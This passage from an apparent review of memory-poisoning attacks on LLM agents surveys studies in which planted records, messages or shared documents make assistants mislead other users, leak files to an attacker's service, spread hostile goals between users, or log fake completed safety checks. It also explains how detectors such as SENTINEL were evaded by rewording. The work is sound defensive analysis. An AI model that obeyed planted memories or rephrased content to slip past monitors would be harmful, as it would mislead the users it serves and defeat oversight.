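| | Tool's output | 63.8% |
| | Message from another agent | 63.9% |
| Form of the memory | Whole passages | 67.9% |
| | Passages with summaries | 63.1% |
| | Separate facts | 56.6% |

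They conclude that tools and other agents are the more critical routes, but a three-point difference is weak support for this, and it doesn't hold for every model. On GLM-4-32B, user messages did the most damage, at 68.1 per cent against 63.6 for tools and 62.2 for other agents. With no defence, the pipeline stores every record whatever its source, so the difference can't come from agents being more likely to store what a tool returns.

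The difference between routes may come from the cases themselves, since each route has its own set. There are 481 cases for users and 513 for tools, but 233 for other agents because reviewers rejected many of those as implausible. Conditional records succeeded 31 percentage points more often than openly false ones. If conditional records replaced openly false ones in a tenth of one route's cases, that route's average would rise by about three points. A model might also trust a tool more than a person, but the benchmark doesn't test that.

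The result for memory form is firmer, because all three forms held the same cases and whole passages were the most vulnerable on all ten models. Gao and colleagues explain that a whole passage keeps the attacker's wording together. Splitting it into facts scatters the claim over several records, and the agent may retrieve only the one that shares the most words with the task. Facts may be safer partly because three of them take up less of the prompt than three passages. The facts in this experiment were little more than single sentences, so a model that rewrites what it stores could behave differently. Zhan and colleagues' work on consolidation suggests that rewriting can make a doubtful claim look more authoritative.

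None of the benchmark's cases include a second user with their own account and permissions, though a message from another agent could carry a colleague's text.

### How readily an agent writes and reads

The route and form of a record matter only if the agent stores it and later uses it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, from June 2026, compares two agents that differ in how they store and use records. It gives four reasons an agent may write to long-term memory: to follow an instruction in some text, to follow standing instructions to keep useful information, to summarise a history that has grown too long, or to turn a completed task into a reusable procedure.

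The two agents are OpenClaw and HERMES, and both ran on the model GPT-OSS-120B. HERMES has a broader policy than OpenClaw for saving information, and it summarises its history after only 2,200 characters. It also loads its stored memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the model searches for it.

In each test, the agent did a task that involved hostile text from outside, such as a web page or an email. The researchers then checked whether the attacker's message was in memory and whether it influenced a related task in a new session. The second figure in each cell is a percentage of the messages the agent had stored.

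| What the hostile text does | OpenClaw: stored, then used | HERMES: stored, then used |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to remember something | 18.3%, 44.2% | 42.7%, 86.3% |
| Waits for the user to agree to something | 67.9%, 13.8% | 76.0%, 92.8% |
| Repeats a claim until the agent summarises | 45.1%, 11.3% | 85.2%, 69.9% |
| States a false fact without any instruction | 8.3%, 5.9% | 64.5%, 42.1% |
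| Describes a past success that never happened | 31.7%, 11.7% | 73.3%, 35.5% |
| Adds a harmful step to a reusable procedure | Not applicable | 58.3%, 61.7% |

The five attacks that apply to both agents had an overall success rate of about 5 per cent on OpenClaw and 44 per cent on HERMES, calculated by multiplying the two figures in each cell and averaging the results. HERMES stored the hostile message twice as often as OpenClaw and used what it had stored almost four times as often. How the agents read their memory therefore mattered more here than how freely they wrote to it. A team could keep a generous storage policy and still reduce its exposure by not having the agent load all of its memory into every session.

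OpenClaw and HERMES differed most on plain false facts. OpenClaw stored few of them because the text included no instruction to do so, while HERMES has a broad policy of storing anything that seems useful. Plain false facts also look the most like a note from an honest colleague.

The comparison is limited because the two agents differ in many ways besides their memory policies, and only one model ran them. For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers supplied the hostile text directly, with a label that marked it as external data, instead of letting the agent fetch it. They also excluded shared stores and attackers who act as users, the two conditions that define Mara's attack. But the mechanism would apply to a shared store. If an agent loaded all of the company's notes into every employee's session, Mara's record wouldn't have to resemble Tom's request.

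### When users share items but not memory

With private memory banks, Mara's records can't enter Tom's prompt directly. She can still send him something that his own agent reads and remembers.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* describes an attack of this kind, called GhostWriter, on personal assistants that monitor a user's inbox. The attacker has no access to the agent or its memory, and only sends the user an ordinary-looking message. In one example, the message claims that a colleague's email address has changed. The assistant stores the claim, and later sends the attacker an email the user meant for that colleague. Across five agent designs and four language models, the assistants stored about 98 per cent of the hostile messages, and about 60 per cent later took effect.

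The attacker may be an outsider or a colleague. A colleague knows the names of people and projects and can use them to make a false message more convincing. In the office example, Mara could write to Tom that Birch has replaced Cedar, and his assistant might save this to memory even if he never reads the message closely.

GhostWriter does not go beyond the first victim, but *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tests whether planted content can spread from one user's assistant into a file, then into a second user's assistant, and so on. The researchers built 36 simulated settings, such as a software team and a group planning a party. Each setting had 3 to 12 people, all with their own assistants, and lasted 10 to 20 time steps. Every assistant kept a private memory and private files, and could not contact the other assistants. The assistants acted only when their users asked them to read, write or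 edit a document, and users shared some of these documents with one another.

At the start, one document contained the attacker's content and all memories were clean. The first hop occurred if the assistant that read the document adopted the attacker's goal, and the second occurred if a document written by that assistant then affected another assistant. The goals ranged from a false preference for a brand of drink to repeatedly running the attacker's software. The researchers ran each setting twice for each of four models.

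| Model | Assistants that took up the goal | Runs with at least 1 hop | At least 2 hops | At least 4 hops | Chance of continuing after each hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 57% | 24% | 0.71 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 67% | 44% | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 92% | 61% | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 93% | 76% | 0.98 |

The last column comes from a simple model of how long a chain survives. If S(h) is the chance of reaching at least h hops, and p is the chance that a chain continues after any given hop, then

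S(h) = S(1) × p^(h−1)

With a p of 0.71, about half of the remaining chains die out every two hops. The estimate of p accounts for chains that stopped only because the simulation ended or everyone was already affected, as happened in almost all of the DeepSeek runs.

Assistants that read an affected document usually took up the goal, in 69 per cent of cases for GPT-5.6 Luna and in all cases for DeepSeek. Only 18 to 55 per cent of clean assistants' reads were of such documents, because affected assistants did not always copy the content into what they wrote. The spread therefore depended as much on whether affected assistants passed the content on in their writing as on whether assistants took up the goal.

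In three larger settings with 30 people each and three planted documents, the content reached 60 to 80 per cent of the assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90 per cent of those on GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek. A few popular documents caused much of the damage. One kept affecting new readers for 41 time steps, so an assistant whose memory had been cleared could have been affected again by rereading it.

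In the main version of the attack, the assistants must also be able to send files to an outside service that the attacker runs. OpenClaw, the software in these tests, allows this by default, but a company can block it. Without this service, the content degraded each time one assistant passed it to another. The attack also breached confidentiality, because 96 to 100 per cent of the affected assistants sent their users' files to the service.

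The attack could spread more slowly in a real office. All the assistants in a run used the same model, and the researchers had tuned the attack to that model. The tuning took 4,002 trial jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna, and they gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. They also fixed in advance who would read which document, so no simulated user could notice something odd in a file and decide not to forward it.

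### What each attacker needed

The studies count success at different points, so the results in the table show what each one found and do not rank the attacks.

| Study | Access assumed | Second user | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues (MINJA) | Ordinary queries to the agent | Yes, simulated users of one common bank | 76.8% of victim queries followed the false reasoning, on average |
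| Tian and colleagues | One message, plus the model's weights | No separate accounts, one store | Chosen answer to 35.6% of questions on the topic, on MemoryOS |
| Gao and colleagues | Text from a user, a tool or another agent | No | 62.6% of answers corrupted |
| *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* | Text in outside material that the agent processes | No, and shared stores excluded | 34% stored on OpenClaw and 67% on HERMES, of which 17% and 65% took effect |
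| *When Agents Remember Too Much* | A message to the user | No, the attacker only writes to the agent's user | About 98% stored, about 60% took effect |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | One document, plus an outside service in the main version | Yes, 3 to 12 users with private memories | 38 to 98% of assistants took up the goal |

None of the five newer studies tests two signed-in colleagues who share a memory bank. Given their results, an attacker could probably plant a record in such a bank with a single message or document. But the evidence that one user's record then misleads another user still comes mainly from MINJA and its re-tests.

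### Disclosed weaknesses and real attacks

Researchers at Cisco found a weakness of this kind in a commercial product, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. They used it to compromise the agent's memory and disclosed it under the name MemoryTrap. Current versions no longer have the weakness. The researchers demonstrated a lasting change to one user's agent. They did not test whether poisoned memory can spread between users, and the warning that it can is an inference from how people share agents and their memories.

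There is much less evidence of use by real attackers. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* mentions "real-world incidents" involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, but it doesn't describe them or separate hostile use from researchers' demonstrations. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites two other reports. In one, OpenAI found that injections that copy themselves into emails, files and Slack messages emerged while it was training its models against attacks. These affected only simulated tools. In the other, Riegler and Gautam counted 506 posts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents, that contained injections aimed at AI readers. Those posts show that someone is trying to influence agents in public, but not that any agent stored the content or passed it to another user.

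None of these accounts describes an attacker who used a shared memory bank to mislead a colleague or another customer. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because victims would seldom notice. Tom, for example, would probably assume that Cedar was taken if he ended up in Birch.

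## Screening records by their content and estimated trust

Victims like Tom would rarely notice anything wrong, so a company can't rely on complaints to find planted records. Software can look for them when a query arrives, before the agent stores a record, and when the agent retrieves that record for another user.

| When the check runs | What it can examine | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| On the query | The user's words, account and recent requests | The agent's answer, and any sign of who will be affected |
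| Before storage | The query with the agent's reasoning, actions and result | The later queries that will retrieve the record |
| At retrieval | The record, the new query and the other retrieved records | The author's session, unless the bank kept it |

MINJA spreads the evidence across these points. Mara's first query contains her whole false explanation, so a query check is most likely to catch the attack there. Her last query is a plain request for Cedar, and a filter that blocked it would also have to block Tom's. A storage check could detect that the agent answered it by booking Birch, which is suspicious but sometimes right. A check on Thursday could compare her record with other requests for Cedar, but her session is long over by then. Lin and colleagues point out that in delayed attacks like this, a check confined to a single turn never covers both the planting and the harm.

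Some designs therefore check records more than once. *When Agents Remember Too Much* proposes AM-Sentry, which has a storage policy with three levels of strictness and an optional screen that checks each retrieved record for hidden instructions and other weaknesses. The screen is probably less likely to flag a record that only states a false fact, such as a claim that a colleague has a new email address.

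### Detectors that read the query

Dong and colleagues tested query checks by having GPT-4o judge each query. They wrote one prompt for the attack on EHRAgent, asking the model to flag queries suggesting that one item's data is stored under another. They also used a general prompt, asking it to flag anything that might carry a risk.

| Agent and data | Attack queries caught, tailored prompt | Attack queries caught, general prompt | Benign queries flagged, general prompt |
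|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | 131 of 135 | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
| EHRAgent, eICU | 130 of 135 | 121 of 135 | 3 of 50 |
| RAP, online shop | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| Question answering, MMLU | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 | 2 of 50 |

The tailored prompt missed only four attack queries on MIMIC-III, fewer than one for each pair of patients. But it checked for a single idea, and the shopping attack relies on a different one, that a product is out of stock. A defender would therefore have to know the attacker's story in advance. Dong and colleagues also give no false-alarm figures for this prompt. Hospitals sometimes merge duplicate patient records, and a clinician who mentioned a real merger might well trigger a false alarm.

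The general prompt flagged two thirds of the benign queries on MIMIC-III and 6 per cent on eICU. Because attacks are rare, even the eICU rate would produce so many false alarms that staff who had to review them would soon stop reading them. If one query in 1,000 is an attack, the general prompt would flag about 67 benign queries on eICU for each attack it caught, so only about 1 alarm in 68 would be real. On MIMIC-III, about 1 alarm in 750 would be real.

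On the shop, the general prompt raised no false alarms but let through 82 attack queries, or about nine for each pair of products. RAP retrieves only three records at a time, so nine planted records could easily be enough.

Dong and colleagues considered other checks but tested them less fully. When they plotted the embeddings of malicious and benign records, the two were mixed together because the attack is designed to store queries that look like everyone else's. A filter based on distance therefore could not separate them. Dong and colleagues also argue that several attackers working together could get around a limit on how many queries one user may send.

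### Why plausible lies are hard to recognise

Suppose two employees each tell the agent that Cedar is closed and that it should use Birch. One has seen the workmen, and the other, Mara, is lying. A filter that reads only the message must treat both the same way, so it either admits the lie or rejects the useful warning. A better language model doesn't help, because the text doesn't show whether the room is actually closed.

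Sharma tries to prove this point formally. The theorem covers any fixed filter that decides from a record's content whether to show it for a given query, and it assumes that fluent text exists close to every query in the embedding space. Sharma concludes that an attacker can always write a false record that passes the filter. This is too strong as stated, since a filter that rejects every record is an exception, and the proof only constructs a record that passes a similarity test. The argument does support the narrower claim that a filter admitting fluent, relevant records cannot reliably exclude the false ones by their content.

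In his experiments, Sharma screened records with a list of forbidden words, a test for unusual text and a test for unusual meaning. Records written in ordinary corporate language passed all three, and the attack then succeeded in all 15 scenarios.

Attackers can also rewrite a record until it passes. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack called FARMA, which plants false entries in an agent's notes about its own reasoning, such as a note that it has already completed a safety check. The paper also proposes a detector, SENTINEL, which looks for signs of forged reasoning. In *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026), an automated attacker received only the list of signs that SENTINEL uses and had a language model reword the entries. The attack then succeeded as often as with no defence, on every model tested.

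A system with access to the facts can check whether a record is true instead of guessing. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* proposes verifying what the agent did, which can expose a note about a check that never took place. This would do little against Mara, because the agent did book Birch in her session. The system would need to check the reason the agent gave. A building calendar could show whether Cedar was closed, and a hospital database could show whether one patient's records had moved. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* suggests a check of that kind as future work, after a defence based on estimated trust failed.

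### Trust scores and temporal decay

That defence gives each candidate record a score between 0 and 1. A guard model judges whether the agent's code is safe and relevant to the question, and whether the agent's answer is correct. Further checks look for dangerous operations and for phrases that redirect one patient's number to another. The system can also rerun the code in an isolated environment. It stores a record only if the final score is high enough.

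The score matters again at retrieval. Temporal decay lowers it as the record ages, on the theory that old information is more likely to be out of date or corrupted. One simple form is

effective trust = t × 2^(−a/h)

where t is the original score, a is the record's age and h is the time in which trust halves. With h set to 30 days and a threshold of 0.5, a record that starts at 0.6 drops out after about eight days, while one that starts at 1.0 lasts for 30. The retrieval filter removes records below the threshold and any that match known attack phrases. It then ranks the rest by both trust and similarity to the new query.

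Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tested this defence against 101 attack queries, once with GPT-4o-mini and once with Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each run, the same model was both agent and guard.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate records | 23 | 151 |
| Rejected | 23 | 69 |
| Accepted | 0 | 82 |
| Malicious records among those accepted | 0 | 54 |
| Average score of rejected records | 0.28 | 0.35 |
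| Score of every accepted record | – | 1.0 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the defence kept out every attack because it rejected every record. The researchers could match only two of the 23 rejected records to attack queries, and they acknowledge that some of the 23 were benign. They think the guard had stopped many attacks before the storage stage. But an agent that stores nothing can't benefit from well-vetted experience the way EHRAgent did in Xiong and colleagues' tests of storage rules.

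With Gemini, two thirds of the stored records were malicious, and each had the highest possible score. The researchers attribute this to the score reflecting the model's confidence in well-phrased justifications more than safety. They recognised the 54 attacks by a label word that their own input filter was designed to look for, so a plain text search could have found them. The guard could also compare answers with the dataset's answer key, which a deployed agent would not have.

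Decay and retrieval filtering could not correct these mistakes. In the GPT-4o-mini run, the bank was empty. In the Gemini run, a simulated retrieval filter with a threshold of 0.5 removed none of the 82 records. The 28 benign records and the malicious ones all scored 1.0, so no threshold could have separated them. Decay would not have helped either, because Mara's records are no older than anyone else's, and as Dong and colleagues note, an attacker can plant them just before the victim asks. Decay may even help her by removing older honest requests for Cedar that could have appeared in Tom's prompt instead of hers.

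### Comparing records with one another

A check at retrieval can use the other retrieved records as evidence. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) bases a defence on the idea that a planted record will lead the agent to reason differently than legitimate records about the same kind of task would.

For each retrieved record, the model first explains how the record bears on the current query. It then reduces the explanation to a reasoning path, a chain of things (e) joined by relations (r):

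e1 –r1→ e2 –r2→ … → eL

The system measures how far each path diverges from the whole set and discards any record whose path exceeds a threshold. Suppose the booking agent retrieves four records for Tom. Three lead from Cedar to its calendar to a booking for Cedar, while Mara's leads from Cedar to Birch. Her record is the outlier, so the agent doesn't use it. The system also keeps the rejected path in a separate store of "lessons". If the agent later plans something similar to a stored lesson, it has to reconsider before acting.

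Wei and colleagues tested this defence on MMLU against an attack that follows MINJA's method. The table gives the attack success rate for two models under this defence and three simpler ones.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 66.3% |
| Language model that judges each record alone | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| Trained classifier | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| Filter for statistically unusual text | 68.9% | 65.6% |
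| A-MemGuard | 25.6% | 23.3% |

Comparing records worked much better than judging each one alone, though about a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. The paper's abstract claims a reduction of over 95 per cent, but that figure fits the success rate at the retrieval stage, which the defence cut from 100 to about 2 per cent against AgentPoison on EHRAgent. In two of the four configurations, 36 per cent of those attacks still succeeded from start to finish.

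Retrieving more records strengthened A-MemGuard's defence. In one EHRAgent configuration, the rate of completed attacks fell from 42 per cent with two records to 4 per cent with eight. In the January 2026 re-test of MINJA, which had no such check, retrieving more records helped the attack because planted records had more chances to reach the prompt. More records help A-MemGuard only if most of them are legitimate, which Wei and colleagues assume.

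That assumption does not hold in MINJA's original test banks, where the attacker had written more than half of the records and nobody else had asked about the victim term. If three of the four retrieved records were Mara's, the honest one would be the outlier. The system might then store the honest record's path as a lesson and steer the agent away from the right answer. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* reports a similar failure. A-MemGuard works when the attacker plants few records, but FARMA adds so many consistent forgeries that they form the consensus.

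A-MemGuard is also difficult to apply to memories made up of isolated facts. *When Agents Remember Too Much* argues that it cannot be applied to them, because such facts offer no comparable reasoning paths. This is slightly too strong, since A-MemGuard has the model write an explanation for each record and could ask for one about a fact. The practical difficulty is finding enough records to compare. An assistant may hold a single note with a colleague's email address, or an old address and a new one, and neither case provides a majority. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned memory, adapted A-MemGuard to its own agents and skips the consensus check when there is only one record, because consensus is then undefined.

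Checking records against a consensus can also screen out accurate news. When Cedar really does close for repairs, the first record of the closure will differ from all the others, and the agent may discard it just when it is most useful.

A system could measure each record's effect on the agent instead of comparing reasoning. It would rerun the task without one record and see whether the agent acts differently. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that this takes K extra runs for K retrieved records. This method could also miss duplicates, since removing one of Mara's records changes little if another one has the same effect.

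### A guarantee against a few planted records

Sharma's SMSR, from June 2026, aims to limit the damage that a few planted records can do, whatever they contain. The system cryptographically signs each record as the agent stores it, using a key that only the server holds, and ignores unsigned records at retrieval. In Sharma's tests, this stopped every attack that wrote directly to the database. The signatures can't stop Mara, because the agent stores her record with a valid signature.

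For records like hers, SMSR relies on repeated random sampling. The system retrieves m candidate records and draws k of them at random. The agent answers the query using only those k, and the system repeats this with a new draw until it has n answers. A language model judge labels each answer correct, malicious or neither. The system then returns an answer with the most common label.

Sharma calls a system (t, δ)-secure if, for every attacker who plants at most t records,

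Pr[the answer is malicious] ≤ δ

If t′ of the m candidates are planted, the chance that a single draw contains none of them is

p = C(m − t′, k) / C(m, k)

Suppose that a malicious answer can win only if more than half of the draws contain a planted record. With an odd number of draws, the guarantee is then the chance of that happening:

δ = Σ C(n, i) (1 − p)^i p^(n−i), summed from i = (n + 1)/2 to n

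Sharma makes five draws of five records each from 20 candidates. A single planted record has a one in four chance of being in each draw, and a 10.4 per cent chance of being in at least three of the five. The guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker adds records. The table compares this guarantee with the measured attack success rate, for 20 honest records and for a small store of 10 honest records plus the planted ones.

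| Planted records | Guarantee, 20 candidates | Measured | Guarantee, small store | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 8.0% | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 40.2% | Not tested | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 68.4% | Not tested | 94.5% | 92.7% |

Each measured rate is an average over 450 trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent. The defence reduced the success rate of Sharma's query-only attack from 65.3 to 5.3 per cent, again with one claim per scenario.

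A single attacker can therefore defeat the defence by supplying many records. MINJA uses 10 or 15 different queries for each pair of terms. If five of Mara's records were among the 20 candidates, the formula would give a bound of 95 per cent, and with 15, almost 100 per cent.

An operator can respond by retrieving more candidates. Sharma's rule of thumb is 19 candidates for each planted record, which keeps δ at about 10 per cent. His formula gives about 9.5 per cent for five planted records among 95 candidates, which contradicts his claim that no number of candidates helps against five or more. The main problem with a large pool is that the agent is more likely to miss the relevant records. If the bank contains four honest requests for Cedar, a draw of five from 20 candidates misses all of them 28 per cent of the time. A draw of five from 95 misses them all 80 per cent of the time, leaving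 the agent to answer Tom without a useful example.

Sharma suggests limiting t by setting quotas on how much each user can write, removing near-duplicates, and keeping audit logs. The quotas do the most to make the guarantee meaningful, but they work only if one person can't use several accounts.

The guarantee's proof assumes that a malicious answer needs more than half of the votes, but the printed algorithm returns the most common of three labels, so a malicious answer can win without a majority. With seven draws, three malicious answers would beat two correct answers and two labelled neither. With five draws, two malicious answers could tie for first place. Depending on how the system breaks ties, the bound for one planted record among 20 could then be as high as 37 per cent.

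A larger difficulty is that the judge relies on a list Sharma specified, giving the correct answer and the false one for every test question, which a deployed system does not have. If a judge could recognise a false answer without such a list, the system could withhold that answer. Instead, the algorithm returns an answer that its judge has labelled malicious whenever that label is the most common.

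Counting labels does solve one problem with counting identical texts. False answers tend to repeat one specific claim in similar words, while honest answers vary, so the false answer can win even when it is in the minority. In a single run of 15 scenarios, the attack succeeded in 14 when the system counted identical texts and in 2 when it counted labels.

The defence needs ten model calls for each query, five for the agent and five for the judge, instead of one. Sharma estimates that running them in parallel would keep the delay to about twice the usual time. On ordinary questions, the share of correct answers fell from 90 to 85 per cent. Those tests comprised 80 trials across four versions of the system, so if each version had 20 trials, the difference is one answer.

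Sharma also compared SMSR with what he calls an A-MemGuard-style defence, which let 3.8 per cent of attacks succeed, compared with 8.0 per cent for SMSR. A-MemGuard compares records with one another, but this version compares the model's answer using memory with its answer without memory, and gives the second if they differ. The test questions were about the policies of an invented company, which a model without memory couldn't know, so this defence probably discarded many correct answers along with the false ones. Sharma doesn't report how many.

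### Slow drift

All these checks look for one bad query or record, or a few in a single prompt. An attacker can instead spread the change over many interactions. Suppose a check allows any record that makes the agent up to 10 percentage points more likely to book Birch when someone asks for Cedar. Ten records that each add 6 points would all pass, and together they would raise the rate from zero to 60 per cent. Lin and colleagues warn that slightly biased memories can accumulate and change an agent's behaviour long before any one of them triggers a safety classifier.

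A University of Regina researcher describes experiments on this problem in an article for The Conversation, republished by Stuff. The researcher and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary examined 2,614 simulated attack trajectories, each a sequence of several steps taken by an agent with memory. The trajectories covered four kinds of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift. Slow-drift and backdoor attacks could evade evaluations that looked only at individual steps, and their effects appeared in later interactions.

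In some trajectories, the agent's behaviour looked more worrying at one stage and less so at the next, before the attack took effect. A monitor that stopped investigating when behaviour improved would miss such a case. The article supports testing agents over whole sequences, but it gives no detection rates, so it doesn't show how often a single-step check would fail.

A company could compare the agent's behaviour with a fixed baseline instead of with the previous day. If the agent had never sent Cedar requests to Birch in January, a rate of 60 per cent in June would stand out. A legitimate change, such as turning Cedar into a storeroom, would also stand out, so someone would have to find the cause. The company would also have to compare specific kinds of request, such as those for client meetings, because a conditional record that affects only those might hardly change the overall average.

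### Comparing protection and cost

Researchers tested the defences against different attacks on different tasks, so the figures below can't establish which defence is best. They do show that researchers measure the drawbacks of protection differently.

| Defence | Effect on the attack | Benign queries or records rejected | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored query prompt (Dong and colleagues) | Caught 96–97% of attack queries on EHRAgent, none elsewhere | Not reported | Not reported |
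| General query prompt (Dong and colleagues) | Caught 32–91% of attack queries | 0–68% | Not reported |
| Trust score, GPT-4o-mini (Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues) | No malicious record stored | All that reached the storage check | Memory stayed empty |
| Trust score, Gemini 2.0 Flash (Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues) | 54 malicious records stored | Not reported separately | Not reported |
| A-MemGuard (Wei and colleagues) | Success cut from about 67% to 23–26% on MMLU | Not reported | Accuracy changed by −12 to +14 points on other tasks |
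| SMSR (Sharma) | Success cut from 65.3% to 5.3% with one false claim | Not reported | 5 points fewer correct answers, ten times as many model calls |

A-MemGuard's gains on ordinary tasks probably come from making the model reason more, since blocking attacks wouldn't explain a 14-point improvement on questions that nobody attacked. Its losses were mostly on health records, where accuracy fell from 83.0 to 71.3 per cent in one configuration.

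In the same tests, false rejections by the trained classifier reduced the agent's accuracy on health records with GPT-4o-mini from 83.0 to 19.1 per cent, and the AgentPoison attack still succeeded every time.

Screening is also more likely to wrongly reject honest users' reports of something unusual, such as a closed room, a merged patient file or a new supplier, because these records look most like an attack. Losing them may barely lower an aggregate accuracy score, since unusual cases are rare, but they are a large part of why a team shares a memory bank.

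Deshmukh and Das observe in *MemShield* that coordinated attacks leave traces in metadata, while existing defences check only content. Their defence begins with a detector that examines the metadata of the retrieved records as a group. For Mara's attack, the useful trace would be that a single account had sent dozens of nearly identical requests for one room, which can be detected only if the bank stores the author's identity with each record.

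## Separating users' memories and controlling what crosses between them

A system that stores each author's identity can refuse to retrieve Mara's records when it is working for Tom, as well as look for suspicious accounts. This defence doesn't require anyone to distinguish a lie from a useful warning, which content detectors could not do reliably, but the system must apply the rule every time it reads a record.

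### Where to enforce ownership

An operator can give each user a separate memory store, so that Tom's agent never opens Mara's. A badly written search then can't return her data, provided the agent opened the right store. The operator has to maintain one store per user.

A common store with an ownership filter is easier to run. *AIM*, which applies its filter inside the search index, defines the records m that user u may retrieve:

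V(u, m) = (m is public) or (m is private and u owns m)

If the filter runs after the search, one user's records can crowd out another's. Suppose the booking agent finds the three closest records in the whole bank and then removes those that Tom may not use. If Mara owns all three, Tom's agent gets nothing, even if his own earlier booking was the fourth closest. Mara could deprive his agent of its memory this way, though she couldn't mislead it. AIM searches only permitted records, so hers never compete with his.

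Search is rarely the only way to reach a record. An administrator's page, a link in a log or another tool may fetch one directly by its identifier, and a filter on the search does nothing there. In this pseudocode, the first function is safe and the second is not:

```
search_memory(session, query):
    return nearest(bank, query, limit = 3,
                   where owner = session.user)

open_record(session, id):
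    return bank[id]
```

The second function returns any record to anyone who has its identifier. If an old note in Tom's session contained the identifier of Mara's record, his agent could load that record into the prompt. The repair is an ownership check on the returned record:

```
open_record(session, id):
    r = bank[id]
    if r exists and r.owner = session.user:
        return r
    return "not found"
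```

The reply is the same whether the record is missing or belongs to someone else, so a caller can't use it to find out which records exist.

Functions that change records need the same check. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for agents' memory operations, has a review page where a person can approve, reject or merge an agent's memories. Each change goes through only if a single row matches both the record's identifier and the agent's identifier. All reviewers share one credential, though, so the check keeps agents' memories separate but does not distinguish between reviewers.

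### What providers do

*Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes strict isolation as normal in commercial systems. According to the paper, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mem0, a memory system that developers can add to their own agents, all tie a user's long-term memory to a unique identifier and block other users from accessing it. A malicious user's queries can retrieve only that user's own records. If this is right, MINJA would fail between two personal accounts on such a service, because the victim's agent never searches the store that the attacker's queries write to.

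The protection depends on what the identifier stands for. Anthropic's Claude Tag, for example, organises its notes by Slack channel, so colleagues in a channel share them even if their personal accounts are separate. With a component like Mem0, the developer who builds it into a product has to supply the right identifier. If a company gave its booking agent a single identifier for the whole staff, everyone would share one memory bank, no matter how well the component separated memories by identifier.

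Lum and Zhang (2026) ran into this problem while building the system described in *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization*, in which several agents share what they know about a user. When the system used an agent's identifier in place of the user's, tests running at the same time contaminated one another's memories. They moved the choice of identifier into a central layer, which looks first for a user identifier attached to the request, then for the most recent session, then in a list of identifiers it has seen before. If all of these fail, it falls back on the agent's own identifier, which can cause the same contamination. The most recent session could also belong to the wrong person in a service where Mara and Tom are both signed in. Refusing the request would be safer than guessing which user it belongs to.

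Dong and colleagues cite ChatGPT as evidence that shared memory banks are common, writing that its "Improve the model for everyone" setting lets all users share their saved memories. This seems to conflict with the isolation that Gao, Chen and colleagues describe. The setting's name suggests instead that people's data is used to train later models. Training could let one person's data influence everyone's answers, but it would do so by changing the model's weights. MINJA requires the agent to retrieve one person's record and place it in another person's prompt, which Dong and colleagues never tested on ChatGPT. The example therefore gives little support to the assumption of a shared bank.

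### Missing and misplaced filters

Working software has had a missing filter of the kind in the pseudocode. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) reports tests in which a memory system called AgentMemory failed to keep users' records apart. According to a later issue report, AgentMemory's shared search function left out the filter that should have limited results to one agent.

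Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They tested MemClaw, a memory service that some of them had built and that was already in commercial use. MemClaw divides each tenant's agents into groups called fleets, which in an office might be departments. A record can be open to the whole tenant, to one fleet or to one agent.

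Each agent also has a trust level. A level-1 agent may write within its own fleet, but it needs level 2 or higher to read other fleets' records. On 30 May 2026, the researchers gave a level-1 agent the identifier of a record in another fleet, and MemClaw returned the record. The service had correctly identified the agent, but the function that fetched the record checked only the tenant.

The operators repaired the function the next day by adding one condition that the search function already contained. In a new test, level-1 agents failed in all 36 attempts to read another fleet's records, while level-2 agents succeeded in all 36 of theirs.

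The researchers also tested MemClaw's search with four fleets of six agents. One agent in each fleet wrote two secrets, one for its fleet and one for itself alone, and all 24 agents then searched for all eight secrets. MemClaw returned the record in 72 of the 164 searches where the agent had no right to it, and failed to return it in 4 of the 28 searches where the agent was entitled to it.

Margalit and colleagues attribute this to a filter that works only partially alongside similarity ranking. But the counts also fit a simpler pattern, in which the service returned every fleet secret to everyone and every private secret to no one. Agents searched for another fleet's shared secret 72 times and for their own private secret 4 times, so this pattern would produce the same totals. The paper doesn't break the results down this way, and another of its tests is evidence against the pattern, since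 agents in other fleets found a fleet's facts in none of 80 searches.

The design of the search function may matter more than the exact rate. A program searching MemClaw can optionally list the fleets it wants results from. This helps an honest program narrow its results, but a filter that acts as a boundary has to come from the signed-in identity, as in the pseudocode, so that a caller can't widen it or leave it out.

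According to the paper's summary, isolation between tenants held throughout. But all the tests ran inside a single tenant, and the limitations section lists cross-tenant access as untested. The evidence for this outer boundary is therefore the researchers' knowledge of their own code. The failures occurred at the inner boundary, between Mara and Tom.

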